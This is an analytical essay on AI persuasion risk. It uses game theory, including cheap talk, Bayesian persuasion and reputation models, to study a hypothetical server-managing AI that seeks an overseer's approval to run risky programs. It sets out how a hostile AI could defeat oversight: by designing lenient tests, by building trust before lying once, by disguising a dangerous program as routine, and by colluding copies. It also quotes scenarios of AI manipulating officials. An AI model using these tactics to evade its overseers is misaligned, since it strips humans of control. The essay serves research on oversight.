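# Whether AI persuasion can cause catastrophic harm, and how far listeners can protect themselves by ignoring cheap talk

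## The argument that listeners can ignore what an AI says

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems, mostly chatbots that run on large language models, to change what people believe or do. Some researchers and company heads fear that it could cause a catastrophe. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the classic scenario, in which an AI that cannot yet act in the world on its own convinces humans to act for it. Sceptics reply that words do little to sway anyone who has reason to distrust the speaker.

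Suppose that an AI system looks after a large company's servers and must ask an engineer, its overseer, before it does anything risky. It asks her to let it run a program with full access to the network, and writes that the program will repair a fault and is safe. She has no time to read the code. Refusing a safe program would lose the company a night's work, but if she approves a dangerous one, the system may copy itself to machines that nobody at the company controls. The system has the information to tell whether the program is safe, and she does not. But a system trying to escape her control would send the same assurance, just as easily as an honest one would, so the assurance by itself gives her no new reason to approve. She can ignore it and decide based on what she already knew about such programs and systems.

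### Terms and routes

The AI system here is the *sender*, the party that makes a claim, and the engineer is the *receiver*, the party that decides what to do after hearing it. Economists call a message like this *cheap talk* because the sender gives up nothing by sending it, it binds nobody, and the receiver cannot verify it. If the system had attached a test that the engineer could rerun herself, she would have had evidence and not just talk. *Discounting* is giving a claim less weight because of who makes it, what they want and whether anyone can check it. An overseer who acts as though no message had come has discounted it completely. Most people probably still give the claim some weight, and how much they give it matters a good deal.

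*Persuasion* is harder to define. Broadly, it means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, without force or payment. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on language models, use the word in much this way but add that the target must be able, in principle, to resist. Their definition covers open appeals to reason and evidence as well as *manipulation*, which works by deceiving people or exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, limits the word to reasons that people can inspect and reject. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, uses it more broadly, to include deception, relationship-building, the hijacking of attention and the discovery of new religions.

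The broad sense suits a question about catastrophe better, because an AI seeking the engineer's approval would be unlikely to confine itself to sound arguments. Jones and Bergen concede that there may often be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion, for instance when someone selects only the facts that help their case. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. They leave intent out of the definition because a system can persuade people of things its designers never had in mind.

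*Catastrophe* means mass death, or a lasting loss of people's power to govern themselves or to control AI systems. Burtell and Woodside warn of something close to the second of these, a loss of human control over our own future. Swindling a pensioner is not a catastrophe, and neither is one bad approval by one engineer, unless it leads to something far larger.

Writers on the subject describe four ways AI persuasion might lead to catastrophic harm. An AI could win over a few people who already have power. The post *slightly super persuasion will do*, on the forum LessWrong, names the heads of AI companies as the obvious first targets. An AI could also recruit helpers to carry out tasks it cannot do itself. It could shift mass opinion by talking directly to millions of people at once. Or it could become the adviser everyone defers to, so that it no longer has to argue for anything.

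### The argument in five steps

The sceptical reply has no standard statement in the literature on AI, so this section reconstructs it from essays, reviews and forum threads.

1. On all of these routes the AI needs people to cooperate.
2. Its claims are free to make and hard to check.
3. The listeners know that it may want something they do not.
4. Listeners who know this give its claims no weight.
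5. So persuasion alone is a weak route to catastrophe.

The claim that an AI would need human cooperation rests on threat models and expert judgement, because nobody can run the experiment. It is close to a truism today, but how long it will stay one is less clear. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, says that the date at which AI could sustain itself without people depends on humanoid robots. An AI might therefore need people only until such robots are ready. In the discussion of the LessWrong post, one reader asks what a superbly persuasive AI would do with its power if it could not run a civilisation without humans. Another answers that it would convince everyone that researchers had solved the safety problem, speed up the deployment of robots that can do the work, and then take over.

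Game theory can show what a listener should do with a claim she cannot verify, but we have to look at what AI systems actually tell people to learn how many of their claims are like that. Many can be checked. Given a day, the engineer could run the program on an isolated machine and watch what it does. Jones and Bergen describe work by Costello and colleagues, who used language models to weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories and attributed this partly to the models' knowledge of obscure variants of those theories and of the counterarguments to them. A doubter can look such things up. A listener who ignored everything that is free to say would lose this checkable information along with the empty assurances.

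Testing the third premise, that listeners know the AI may have other aims, requires surveys and observation of how people use these systems. The engineer does know this, and she doesn't have to decide whether a machine can want anything in the full sense. Jones and Bergen list three ways a model could come to produce deceptive text, none of which assumes that it has wants: its training data contained examples, its developers rewarded it for deceiving, or someone's instructions led it to deceive. Any of the three is enough reason for her to be suspicious.

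Many listeners are in a worse position than she is. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, another forum essay, cites entirely AI-generated Reddit posts that fooled hundreds of thousands of people. It also describes a hypothetical politician whose AI tries to make him distrust a longtime adviser. The AI accuses the adviser itself, but the politician's chief of staff also remarks that the adviser has been absent lately, a think tank publishes unflattering graphs, and letters from constituents press the issue that the adviser told him to leave alone. The AI is behind all of this in some way, so the politician could distrust it completely and still believe his chief of staff.

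The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, that such listeners give the claims no weight. That premise conflates what a sensible person should do, which is a question for game theory, with what real people do, which has to be tested in controlled experiments. The formal models support the premise only under some conditions.

The best sceptical argument about real people comes from Barnes (2021), who is herself worried about AI persuasion. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, which draws heavily on Carl Shulman's ideas, she argues that evolution should have left few easy tricks for a stranger to use on us, because our ancestors gained both by manipulating others and by resisting manipulation. She adds that deliberate attempts to find such tricks, such as the CIA's MKUltra programme, had little success. Political canvassing in the United States seems to have small effects, if any, and only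 about 5 percent of Americans changed their party leaning between 2011 and 2017.

This is decent evidence for a narrower claim than the premise. Barnes's conclusion covers short interactions in which an untrusted party tries to change people's actions in important ways. A listener who is hard to move in those conditions may still give some weight to what the speaker says, and the conditions may not hold. When people spend months with an AI companion, she thinks the better comparison is a charismatic and opinionated spouse.

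The essay on misaligned AIs disputes the premise that listeners can ignore what an AI says. It argues that believing a very capable AI will usually benefit them, so the common picture of a persuader as a salesman is wrong. In its invented example, a politician dismissed his AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, his state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs, and he learned to listen to the AI. Officials who stay suspicious will also work more slowly than rivals who do not. The essay assumes a bad case throughout, in which AIs try hard to deceive and nobody takes precautions, but its point about incentives also applies to the engineer. If the system has made two hundred requests and every one turned out well, she has every reason to use that record when judging the next request. She would be discarding it if she treated the request as pure noise, and refusing the request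 would lose a night's work for what is probably nothing.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the most prominent sceptics, discuss arrangements in which a human must approve every decision an AI makes in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think that in most scenarios the human becomes a rubber stamp or the arrangement loses out to a less safe competitor, so they recommend other controls as well, such as audits, monitoring and strict limits on what a system can access. In giving this sensible advice, they come close to granting that an overseer's power to ignore what she hears is a weak safeguard if she seldom uses it.

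### A strong and a modest version

Whether the argument succeeds then depends on how strong a conclusion it is meant to support. The strong conclusion is that an AI's words cannot influence any listener. The modest one is that persuasion does influence people but is a weaker route to catastrophe than others, such as breaking into computer systems.

One counterexample is enough to refute the strong version of this argument, and Burtell and Woodside give one. In 2022 Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. He knew what LaMDA was, but became convinced that it was sentient, and went public with the claim after his supervisor dismissed it and put him on leave. Nobody at Google had meant the model to convince him of anything. *Slightly super persuasion will do* adds the example of people with so-called AI psychosis,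 some of whom have wrecked their lives under the influence of a chatbot. Such people may be rare, but if one person in a million is susceptible, a system with a billion users would still reach a thousand of them. They may not be the people a scheming AI would need most, who are young professionals with technical skills. One reader of the post has the impression that this group is surprisingly resistant to growing attached to an AI.

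Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence (quoted in Tadepalli). *Superhuman persuasion* means persuasion more effective than that of the best humans under the same conditions. It does not mean that an AI could convince everyone of anything, which is an overblown version of the fear. The essay on misaligned AIs disclaims the idea that an AI could convince people that 1 + 1 = 3. Its argument requires only that an AI can make people believe slightly crazy things, such as that the adviser is disloyal. Showing that AI lacks unlimited power to persuade therefore does little to refute the concern.

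The modest version of the argument comes mainly from Narayanan and Kapoor. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest, because they think human persuaders are already close to the limit of what is possible. They stress the condition about self-interest. In many tests of AI persuasion, the subject gives up nothing and only reports a belief. In others, the subject gives up something small, such as a £20 bonus that goes to charity, and people already give to charity voluntarily. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such results do not necessarily show whether an AI could get someone to do something dangerous.

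A critical essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, lists their forecasts about persuasion among those that events have falsified or soon will. The evidence against them has certainly grown. Import AI reports that in June 2026 researchers found frontier AI more persuasive in conversation than the best-prepared human experts they could recruit. But according to Tadepalli, the participants in that study changed their views on policy issues and gave money to charity, and neither is the kind of self-harming act that the prediction concerns. Read strictly, the prediction has not been falsified so far, though one can fairly object that this is partly because no ethics board would approve a proper test.

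Other sceptics think the obstacle is getting people to listen in the first place. Tadepalli accepts the laboratory results but finds no sign of comparable effects in the world. *Don't Panic Yet* stresses how hard it is in elections to reach the intended audience, let alone change its mind. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that a chatbot that slipped its arguments into ordinary use over eight weeks shifted attitudes only about a tenth as far as a single, openly persuasive conversation. Since a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation, Kalla infers that survey experiments overstate the danger to democracies. These points considerably weaken the argument that AI could cause catastrophe by swaying mass opinion, but they apply much less to the engineer, whose job is to read what the system sends her.

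The modest version also has a social form, which *slightly super persuasion will do* attributes to a friend of the author. The friend holds that there is something like an efficient market for power. People notice a new trick, resist it and push back, whereas a hacker can take over a computer suddenly. The paper replies that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte took over states despite such resistance, and suggests that a patient AI could back many human proxies and drop the ones who fail. These three cases show that such takeovers happen, but they are weak evidence that anyone can bring one about on purpose, because most people with such ambitions fail.

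The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest about how persuasion compares with other threats. Barnes ranks it as a smaller threat than the standard scenarios in which AI systems escape human control, and the LessWrong post predicts that an AI would find much faster paths to power than working through a human proxy. They disagree with the sceptics over the word "alone". Barnes points out that an AI with superhuman skill at planning would have manipulation as just one tool among several. The engineer's approval does no damage by itself, but it gives the program network access that it could use to do damage. If the program can ask her every evening, a single mistaken approval is enough to give it that access.

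## What theory says about claims that cannot be checked

How much weight the engineer should give the system's assurance depends on how often such programs are safe, how bad a mistake would be for her, and what the system's goal is. Game theorists assign a number to each. Suppose 30 percent of the programs the system asks to run are safe, and the engineer knows this. Approving a safe program is worth +1 to her, approving a dangerous one −1, and refusing 0. The system can tell whether a program is safe, but its goal is approval either way.

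### An assurance that changes nothing

If the engineer hears nothing and approves, her expected payoff is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4, so she does better to refuse. She should approve only if she thinks the program is more likely to be safe than not. So the system needs a message that raises her belief that the program is safe from 0.3 to at least 0.5.

Suppose that the sentence "I have checked this program and it is safe" would do it. A system with a dangerous program would send it as readily as one with a safe program, so the engineer is certain to hear the same words in both cases. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new information, gives her

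(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.3.

Her belief has not changed, so the sentence doesn't win her approval after all. Cleverer wording fails for the same reason. If any message could win her over, the system would always send one that did, and every message she received would leave her at least 50 percent confident that the program was safe. But only 30 percent of the programs are safe, and if she reasons correctly, her confidence must average 30 percent across the messages she receives. So no message can persuade her, and she always refuses.

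This outcome is a *babbling equilibrium*: the messages carry no information and the receiver rightly ignores them. It is an equilibrium because neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour alone. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, part of an MIT course on game theory, notes that every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, and that there is no other kind when the sender always wants a yes. (Strictly speaking, a system with no hope of approval has no reason to care what it says, so it might let slip a hint. The hint could never be strong enough to change her decision.)

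Babbling protects the engineer here only because she would have refused anyway, since ignoring the system leaves her with the belief she started with. If 60 percent of the programs were safe, she would approve every request, and 40 percent of those programs would be dangerous. If the loss from a dangerous program were 99 instead of 1, she would refuse by default unless she started out at least 99 percent sure that the program was safe. This supports the sceptical argument where it most needs support, because a catastrophe is the sort of loss that should make refusal the default.

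To stay safe, the overseer also turns down the three requests in ten that are for safe programs. She gains nothing, while an overseer who could tell which programs were safe would gain 0.3 per request on average.

### When interests partly agree

A system that wants approval whatever the facts is an extreme case. Dean's *Cheap Talk* (2017), lecture notes from Columbia University, gives a bomb disposal squad as the opposite extreme. Its members can take each other's word because they all want the same thing. The notes also describe a village in which a hunt succeeds only if everybody joins in. Each villager knows privately how burdensome hunting would be for him, and for some the burden may be too great. Without talk, nobody hunts, because each doubts that all the others will turn up. If they each say yes or no first, and hunt only after a unanimous yes, the hunt can go ahead, even though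 anyone can say yes without effort or commitment.

Most speakers are somewhere in between. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a speaker can convey when the two sides want similar but not identical things. In the standard version of their model, the receiver chooses a quantity rather than yes or no. Suppose the engineer decides how much network access to give a program, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the system knows the right amount, which is equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale. Her loss is the square of the gap between what she grants and the right amount. The system's loss is the square of the gap between what she grants and the amount it prefers, which is the right amount plus *b*. Here *b* is the system's bias, the extra access it always wants.

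She cannot rely on exact figures from the system. With a bias of 0.1, a system whose program needed 0.4 would ask for 0.5 if it expected her to believe it. If she learned to subtract 0.1, it would ask for more. Vaguer messages can still inform her. Suppose the system says "a little" when the right amount is below some cutoff *x* and "a lot" when it is above. She then grants the middle of the range indicated, which is *x*/2 for "a little" and (1 + *x*)/2 for "a lot".

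These words keep their meaning only if a system exactly at the cutoff has no reason to prefer one to the other. Such a system would like *x* + *b*, so this amount must lie halfway between the two grants:

*x* + *b* = 1/4 + *x*/2, and therefore *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. The engineer grants 0.15 or 0.65, and a system at the cutoff, which would like 0.4, is 0.25 away from each. Systems below the cutoff prefer the small grant and those above it prefer the large one, so no system gains by using the wrong word. As the bias grows, the cutoff falls, reaching 0 when *b* = 1/4. At that bias or above, every system would say "a lot", and the engineer would learn nothing. Using more messages requires a smaller bias, and three are possible only if the bias is below 1/12. The table gives the best the engineer can do at several levels of bias.

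| Bias *b* | Most messages that can differ in meaning | Cutoffs | Engineer's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | none needed | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

Even with a bias of 0.1, listening removes more than 60 percent of the loss she would suffer by ignoring the system. Crawford and Sobel proved that communication in their model always takes this form, with the sender revealing only which interval the truth lies in, and that talk can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer. Their theorem was correct, but their proof that such equilibria exist contained mistakes, which Kono and Kandori (2021) fixed in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*.

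A sender who always wants more is most believable when it asks for less, so "a little" is the more informative message. It narrows the truth to a range 0.3 wide, while "a lot" leaves a range of 0.7.

So the premise that informed listeners give an AI's claims no weight is too broad in theory. It holds for a system that would seek full access whatever the repair required. But if an assistant only leans towards doing a bit too much, an engineer who ignored its claims would lose useful information.

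Even a sender that cares only about getting a yes can sometimes say something useful if it has more than one thing to offer. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants to make a sale and doesn't mind which good he sells. The buyer can believe him about which is better because he gains nothing by naming the wrong one, and the chance of a sale rises from a half to two thirds. Suppose the system offers the engineer two programs, each with a 30 percent chance of being safe, and she can approve at most one. If the system names a safe program whenever there is one, the program it names is safe 51 percent of the time (1 − 0.7²), which is just enough for her to approve it. Without the system's message, she would certainly have refused both. Approving isn't a mistake, because by her own payoffs it is slightly better on average than refusing.

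This works only if the system is indifferent between the programs. If it slightly prefers to run a dangerous one, it will name that one when it can, and she will again learn nothing from what it says. Wolitzky raises a similar doubt about whether such equilibria would survive small changes in what the sender wants.

She could also ask a second system, then approve the program if both call it safe, refuse it if both call it dangerous, and shut both systems down if they disagree. If each system would rather have the program refused than be shut down, neither gains by being the only one to lie, and honest answers become an equilibrium. Wolitzky sets out a general version of this scheme, which assumes that the receiver has a punishment every sender dislikes more than anything else she might do. Wolitzky concedes that this assumption isn't necessarily realistic. The scheme also assumes that the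 two systems cannot coordinate. Two copies of the same model might well both call every program safe, and if she still trusted their agreement, she would approve everything.

### Claims that cost more when they are false

A listener may also believe someone whose interests conflict with her own if the claim would have been harder or more expensive to make had it been false. Michael Spence's 1973 model of education is the classic example. Suppose half of all workers are able and produce 10, the other half are less able and produce nothing, and employers cannot tell them apart. A unit of schooling costs an able worker 1 and a less able worker 2. If employers pay 10 to anybody with six units of schooling and nothing to the rest, an able worker spends 6 to earn 10. A less able worker would have to spend 12, so he doesn't get the schooling. Employers can then infer ability from schooling even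 if the schooling taught nothing. Biologists explain some animal displays in the same way. A gazelle that sees a predator may leap high with stiff legs, which a sick gazelle couldn't do, so the predator has reason to look for easier prey.

A signal can help a listener tell honest senders from dishonest ones only if it is harder for the dishonest ones to produce. This makes text from a language model hard to judge. If a human colleague wrote the engineer ten careful pages about a program, she might infer from the effort that he took it seriously. But a model can write ten pages about a dangerous program about as easily as about a safe one.

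Penalties for lying can deter false messages without burdening honest ones. Suppose approval is worth 1 to the system and the engineer's colleagues later inspect one approved program in ten. If the penalty for a false assurance is greater than 10, the system would lose more than it gains by lying, on average. This might work for routine requests, but it is much less reassuring if the program would let the system escape, because the system may then avoid the penalty.

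*Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) adds to Crawford and Sobel's model a second channel on which misreporting lowers the sender's payoff. As this penalty shrinks towards zero, babbling survives only if it was the only equilibrium without the penalty. Sceptics therefore can't assume that people will ignore each other just because the penalty for misreporting is tiny. But in the engineer's original problem babbling is the only equilibrium, so Kartik's result gives her no reason to start listening.

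### Evidence the listener can check

People don't lie if the penalty for lying is large enough. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) treat cheap talk as the case in which there is no penalty, and truthful disclosure as the case in which the penalty is infinite. Their examples come from company reporting. Outsiders can partly verify an 8-K, the form American companies use to report major events. Managers can shade their earnings forecasts at less risk because a safe-harbour rule protects them.

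*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the theory of *verifiable evidence*, which a sender can withhold but cannot fake undetected, to Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981). The theory's best-known result is that a listener should read silence as bad news. Suppose every program comes with a safety score from 0 to 100, which the system can show or hide but not alter. If the engineer took silence to mean an average score of 50, every system whose program scored higher would show its score. Only systems in the lower half would then stay silent, so she should assume a score of 25. Systems with scores between 25 and 50 would then gain by showing theirs too. This process, which economists call unravelling, repeats until only systems with the lowest score have nothing to gain by showing it.

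For the yes-or-no decision, a test that every safe program passes and every dangerous one fails would solve the engineer's problem. The system would show a pass whenever it had one, and she would approve those programs and refuse the rest. She would gain 0.3 per request without trusting the system. This is far better than babbling, and it is the strongest theoretical reason to ask AI systems for checkable evidence instead of ignoring them.

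She does have to know what evidence the system holds. If it has a test result for only half of the safe programs, silence might mean that the program is dangerous or that nobody ran the test. When the system says nothing, her belief that the program is safe falls from 30 percent to about 18 percent, and she still refuses some safe programs.

Listeners have a harder time when the evidence comes in many pieces and the sender picks which ones to show. Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) imagines a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds really are more likely to have one. The law forbids him to say anything false, but he can leave things out. A listener who simply added up his true statements would reach whatever conclusion he wanted. According to a summary by MinibearRex (2011),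 Yudkowsky's answer is that she must also consider what the arguer could have told her but didn't.

Suppose that a safe program passes any given test 90 percent of the time and a dangerous one 50 percent of the time, with each result independent of the others. The system shows the engineer seven passes, all genuine. If she treats them as seven tests picked at random, her belief that the program is safe rises from 30 percent to 96 percent, and she approves it. But if she knows that the system ran ten tests and would have shown her every pass, she can infer that the program failed the other three, and her belief falls from 30 percent to 17 percent.

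*Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief*, a note on Gwern Branwen's website, explains how a poor argument against someone's view can rationally lead them to hold it more firmly. If the listener assumes that the speaker has chosen his best material, a poor argument suggests that he had nothing better. People do sometimes react this way, and psychologists have tended to call it irrational.

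### Refusing to be argued with

Hardly anyone does sums like these in conversation, but many people have a cruder defence. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (Scott Alexander, 2013) describes it from the author's own experience. As a young man he read the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and found him obviously right. He then found the rebuttals obviously right, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who were nearly as convincing as Velikovsky and contradicted one another. Since they couldn't all be correct, he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He decided to accept what the professors of archaeology said and to let no argument change his mind, however good it sounded.

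Alexander defends this as correct Bayesian reasoning. If false arguments sound as convincing to you as true ones, then how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence of whether it is true, and you should keep your prior belief. The same arithmetic applies to the engineer, who hears identical words whether or not the program is safe. But she ignores the assurance because she knows the system's aims, while Alexander ignores the argument because he knows he cannot reliably tell true arguments from false ones. His policy would therefore apply even to an entirely sincere speaker, which makes it useful against an AI whose aims nobody knows. The sceptical argument needs a defence like this, which people of modest ability can use against much cleverer opponents.

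Alexander acknowledges that this policy has a drawback. People who never learn this helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but he thinks they are also the only ones who can notice that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. A listener who ignores every argument also ignores true warnings. In the version of the engineer's problem where 60 percent of programs are safe, she approves by default. One evening the system writes that she should not run that night's program because it would expose the network. A system whose only goal was to get that night's approval would never write this, so she has good reason to believe the warning. But if she has trained herself to disregard whatever the system writes, she approves the program.

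The policy also gives her no way to decide whom to believe instead. Alexander relies on the professors, and can do so because Velikovsky did not train them. The politician in the essay on misaligned AIs relies on his chief of staff, but the AI has already influenced what the chief of staff says.

### What the protective result assumes

The result that a sensible overseer cannot be talked into a bad approval is sound, but it holds only under several conditions. One is that the engineer knows the system's motives. Suppose she thinks the system is either honest, and calls only safe programs safe, or a schemer that calls every program safe. If she puts the chance of honesty above 57 percent, hearing "it is safe" raises her belief that the program is safe above one half, and she approves. If the system is in fact a schemer, she approves everything and loses 0.4 per request on average, the same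 as if she had approved blindly. Her logic is correct, but she overestimated how likely the system was to be honest, which is an easy mistake to make with a new and little-understood system.

Her prior beliefs must also be right, because under babbling she has nothing else to go on. If 30 percent of programs are safe but she believes that 60 percent are, she approves them all, however sceptical she is of tonight's message. Her estimate may have come from colleagues, documentation or earlier reports by the same system. A sender who can influence those sources may get an unsafe program approved even if she ignores its message.

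The theory also assumes that she can reason without limit. To judge an assurance, she must work out what the system would have written had the facts been different. For filtered evidence, she must do this for everything the system might have shown her, which is easy only when she knows that there were ten tests. Demski argues in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* that even the standard Bayesian treatment of the problem faces a mathematical difficulty. An engineer at the end of a long shift has limited time for this reasoning, and only laboratory tests can show how well real people do it.

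Finally, the calculation assumes that each request is a single encounter in which the system starts with nothing but words. A system that returns every evening can build a reputation by telling the truth for months, and once the engineer has seen two hundred requests turn out well, it is no longer clearly right for her to ignore the next one. A system can also steer her beliefs without making a false statement by deciding in advance which tests to run, a strategy economists call Bayesian persuasion.

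## How a rational listener can still be misled

Suppose the company stops accepting the system's assurances and asks for a test instead. The system designs the test, and the engineer can read the design. The company's own software runs the test on every program and reports a pass or a fail, which the system cannot change. As before, 30 percent of the programs are safe, and the engineer gains 1 from approving a safe program and loses 1 from approving a dangerous one. Although she now has evidence, the system can still get her to approve 60 percent of the programs, twice the share that is safe.

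### A test that the system designs

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, proved this with the example of a prosecutor who chooses what investigation to run and must report the full outcome to a judge. Their numbers match the engineer's. The best test for the system passes every safe program and three in seven of the dangerous ones. Out of 100 requests, all 30 safe programs pass, along with 30 of the 70 dangerous ones. Half of the programs that pass are dangerous, so a pass leaves her exactly 50 percent confident, which is just enough for her to approve. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that a receiver who is indifferent does what the sender wants. If she didn't, the system could make the test very slightly stricter.)

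She knows how the test works and why the system chose it. Six programs in ten pass, which raises her confidence to 50 percent, and a fail lowers it to zero. Her confidence therefore still averages 30 percent, as it did when the system could only talk. The system accepts that some programs will fail so that she will believe a pass. The failures don't hurt the system, because without the test she would have refused those programs anyway.

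If the test passed more than three in seven dangerous programs, or about 43 percent, a pass would leave her less than 50 percent confident that the program was safe, and she would refuse everything. At these payoffs, the same limit applies to any all-clear she can act on, whatever form it takes.

This works only because the system cannot distort or hide the test result. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this the commitment assumption and concede that it is strong. As examples of such commitment, they mention American prosecutors, who must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and medical researchers, who must register a trial before they enrol anyone. According to Habu, Kamenica and Gentzkow's model applies if the audience can trust the sender to follow its announced strategy, and otherwise the exchange is cheap talk. An AI system could commit itself in this way by writing the test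 suite that the company then runs automatically.

Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin study the cases in between, where the sender may be able to secretly alter the report. They find that a small fall in credibility often makes the sender much worse off, though not usually when the sender starts out almost fully credible. The engineer's case shows how this can happen. A system that could alter reports would turn every fail into a pass. If she puts the chance of that at 10 percent, the system can compensate with a stricter test, one that passes 37 percent of dangerous programs, and she will still approve 60 percent of requests. But once she puts the chance above three in seven, her approvals drop from 60 percent to none, because even a flawless test cannot persuade her.

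On average, the designed test leaves the engineer no worse off than if she had ignored it. Per 100 requests, she gains 30 from the safe programs and loses 30 from the dangerous ones, for a total of zero, the same as if she had refused them all. In general, a test can't leave a listener who understands it worse off on average, because she can always ignore it. But she would have gained 30 from a test that caught every dangerous program, so she has a good reason to write the test herself.

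Other people have no such guarantee. Suppose each dangerous approval also makes the company's customers lose 10. They then lose 300 per 100 requests when the engineer follows the designed test, and would lose nothing if she ignored it. She hasn't made a mistake by her own payoffs, but those payoffs don't include the customers' losses.

The result changes if she knows that a dangerous program would do far more damage. The table shows the most lenient test that would still persuade her at different levels of loss, with the gain from a safe program fixed at 1.

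| Loss from a dangerous program | Confidence she needs | Dangerous programs the test can pass | Dangerous approvals per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 43% | 300 |
| 9 | 90% | 4.8% | 33 |
| 99 | 99% | 0.43% | 3 |
| 999 | 99.9% | 0.04% | 0.3 |

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender gains at least as much in their model as in any other form of communication with the same receiver. The last column is therefore the most that any strategy can achieve, on average, against an engineer who reasons correctly from correct beliefs. This supports the sceptic much more than the 60 percent did, but it doesn't make the engineer completely safe. At a loss of 99, a system that asked every evening could get a dangerous program approved about once every eleven months.

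The system also benefits from her having to answer yes or no. If she instead gave each program a share of full network access equal to her confidence that it was safe, a system that valued access in proportion to its amount would gain nothing by designing the test. Her confidence averages 30 percent under any test, so the access she granted would too. She would still be vulnerable to a program that needed only a little access to do damage.

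### Language models in persuasion games

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) describes an experiment based on this theory. In 475 cases drawn from four collections of human arguments and debates, one language model tried to persuade another of a claim. The second model rated its stance from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

In the main comparison, the receiver was always Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. DeepSeek-R1 was the most persuasive sender, raising the receiver's score by an average of 0.23 points in a single round and 1.27 over three rounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised it by 0.14 and 1.04, and GPT-4o by 0.06 and 0.62. These senders all date from 2024 or early 2025. Cheng and You also trained a very small model by rewarding it for successful persuasion, and the gain it produced in the receiver's score over three rounds rose from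 0.21 to 0.38. It also became more persuasive against a receiver it had not trained with.

In this study, Cheng and You tested persuasion only on language models. The 45 people they recruited read transcripts and judged whether the receiving model had updated its views reasonably. The results also depended heavily on the receiving model. In a single round, DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral-7B by 1.48 points, more than six times as far as it moved the Llama model.

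These gains probably don't come from the mechanism that Kamenica and Gentzkow describe. The senders wrote arguments, and they had not announced a test that would have required them to report bad news. A rational receiver's confidence should also be the same, on average, after the conversation as before it. If the receiver's stance roughly followed its confidence, its average score should hardly have changed. The gain of 1.27 points therefore suggests that argument sways small models more than it would sway a rational receiver. Cheng and You acknowledge that their receivers are not perfectly rational, unlike those in the theory.

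### Trust that a hostile adviser earns

A system that cannot choose the tests may still be able to earn the engineer's trust. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations then benefits from exploiting that reputation. According to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), the adviser in such models usually builds trust early on and later exploits it, which destroys the trust from then on.

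A simplified example shows how much this trust can buy. Suppose the system now brings the engineer only programs that it recommends. A friendly system recommends only safe ones. A hostile system does the same until a night of its own choosing, when it recommends a dangerous one. She thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the system is friendly. If she assumes the worst, that a hostile system would choose tonight, then approving gives her on average

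0.9 × gain − 0.1 × loss,

which is positive whenever the possible loss is less than nine times the gain. If the gain is one night's work, she should approve any program that could cost her at most eight nights' work. A hostile system that understands this will tell the truth on small matters, wait for a night when the loss would be just under nine times the gain, and lie once.

Two hundred good requests should raise her confidence above 0.9 only if a hostile system might have lied on some of those nights. If it would have lied 2 percent of the time, it would have had less than a 2 percent chance of getting through all two hundred requests without lying. A clean record would then raise her confidence to 0.998, and she could reasonably risk a loss of about five hundred times the gain. But a patient hostile system would have had the same clean record as a friendly one, in which case her confidence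 should stay at 0.9.

The listener may still be better off for having trusted a hostile system. She gains 200 from two hundred nights of good advice and loses 8 from the one lie. Trusting the system becomes a bad arrangement only if the harm from a single lie can outweigh the benefit of all the good advice, as it would in a catastrophe.

If the overseer can see that tonight's program might cause a loss a thousand times the gain, 90 percent confidence is far too low, and she refuses. So a system cannot win approval for something catastrophic on reputation alone if the overseer recognises the stakes. But a hostile system would present the program as a routine repair, and if she believed it and thought she was risking a loss of 2, she would approve. She therefore has to judge the stakes by what the program's access would allow it to do, not by what the system says it is for. She also has to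 track the combined effect of her approvals, because several programs that are harmless separately could be dangerous together.

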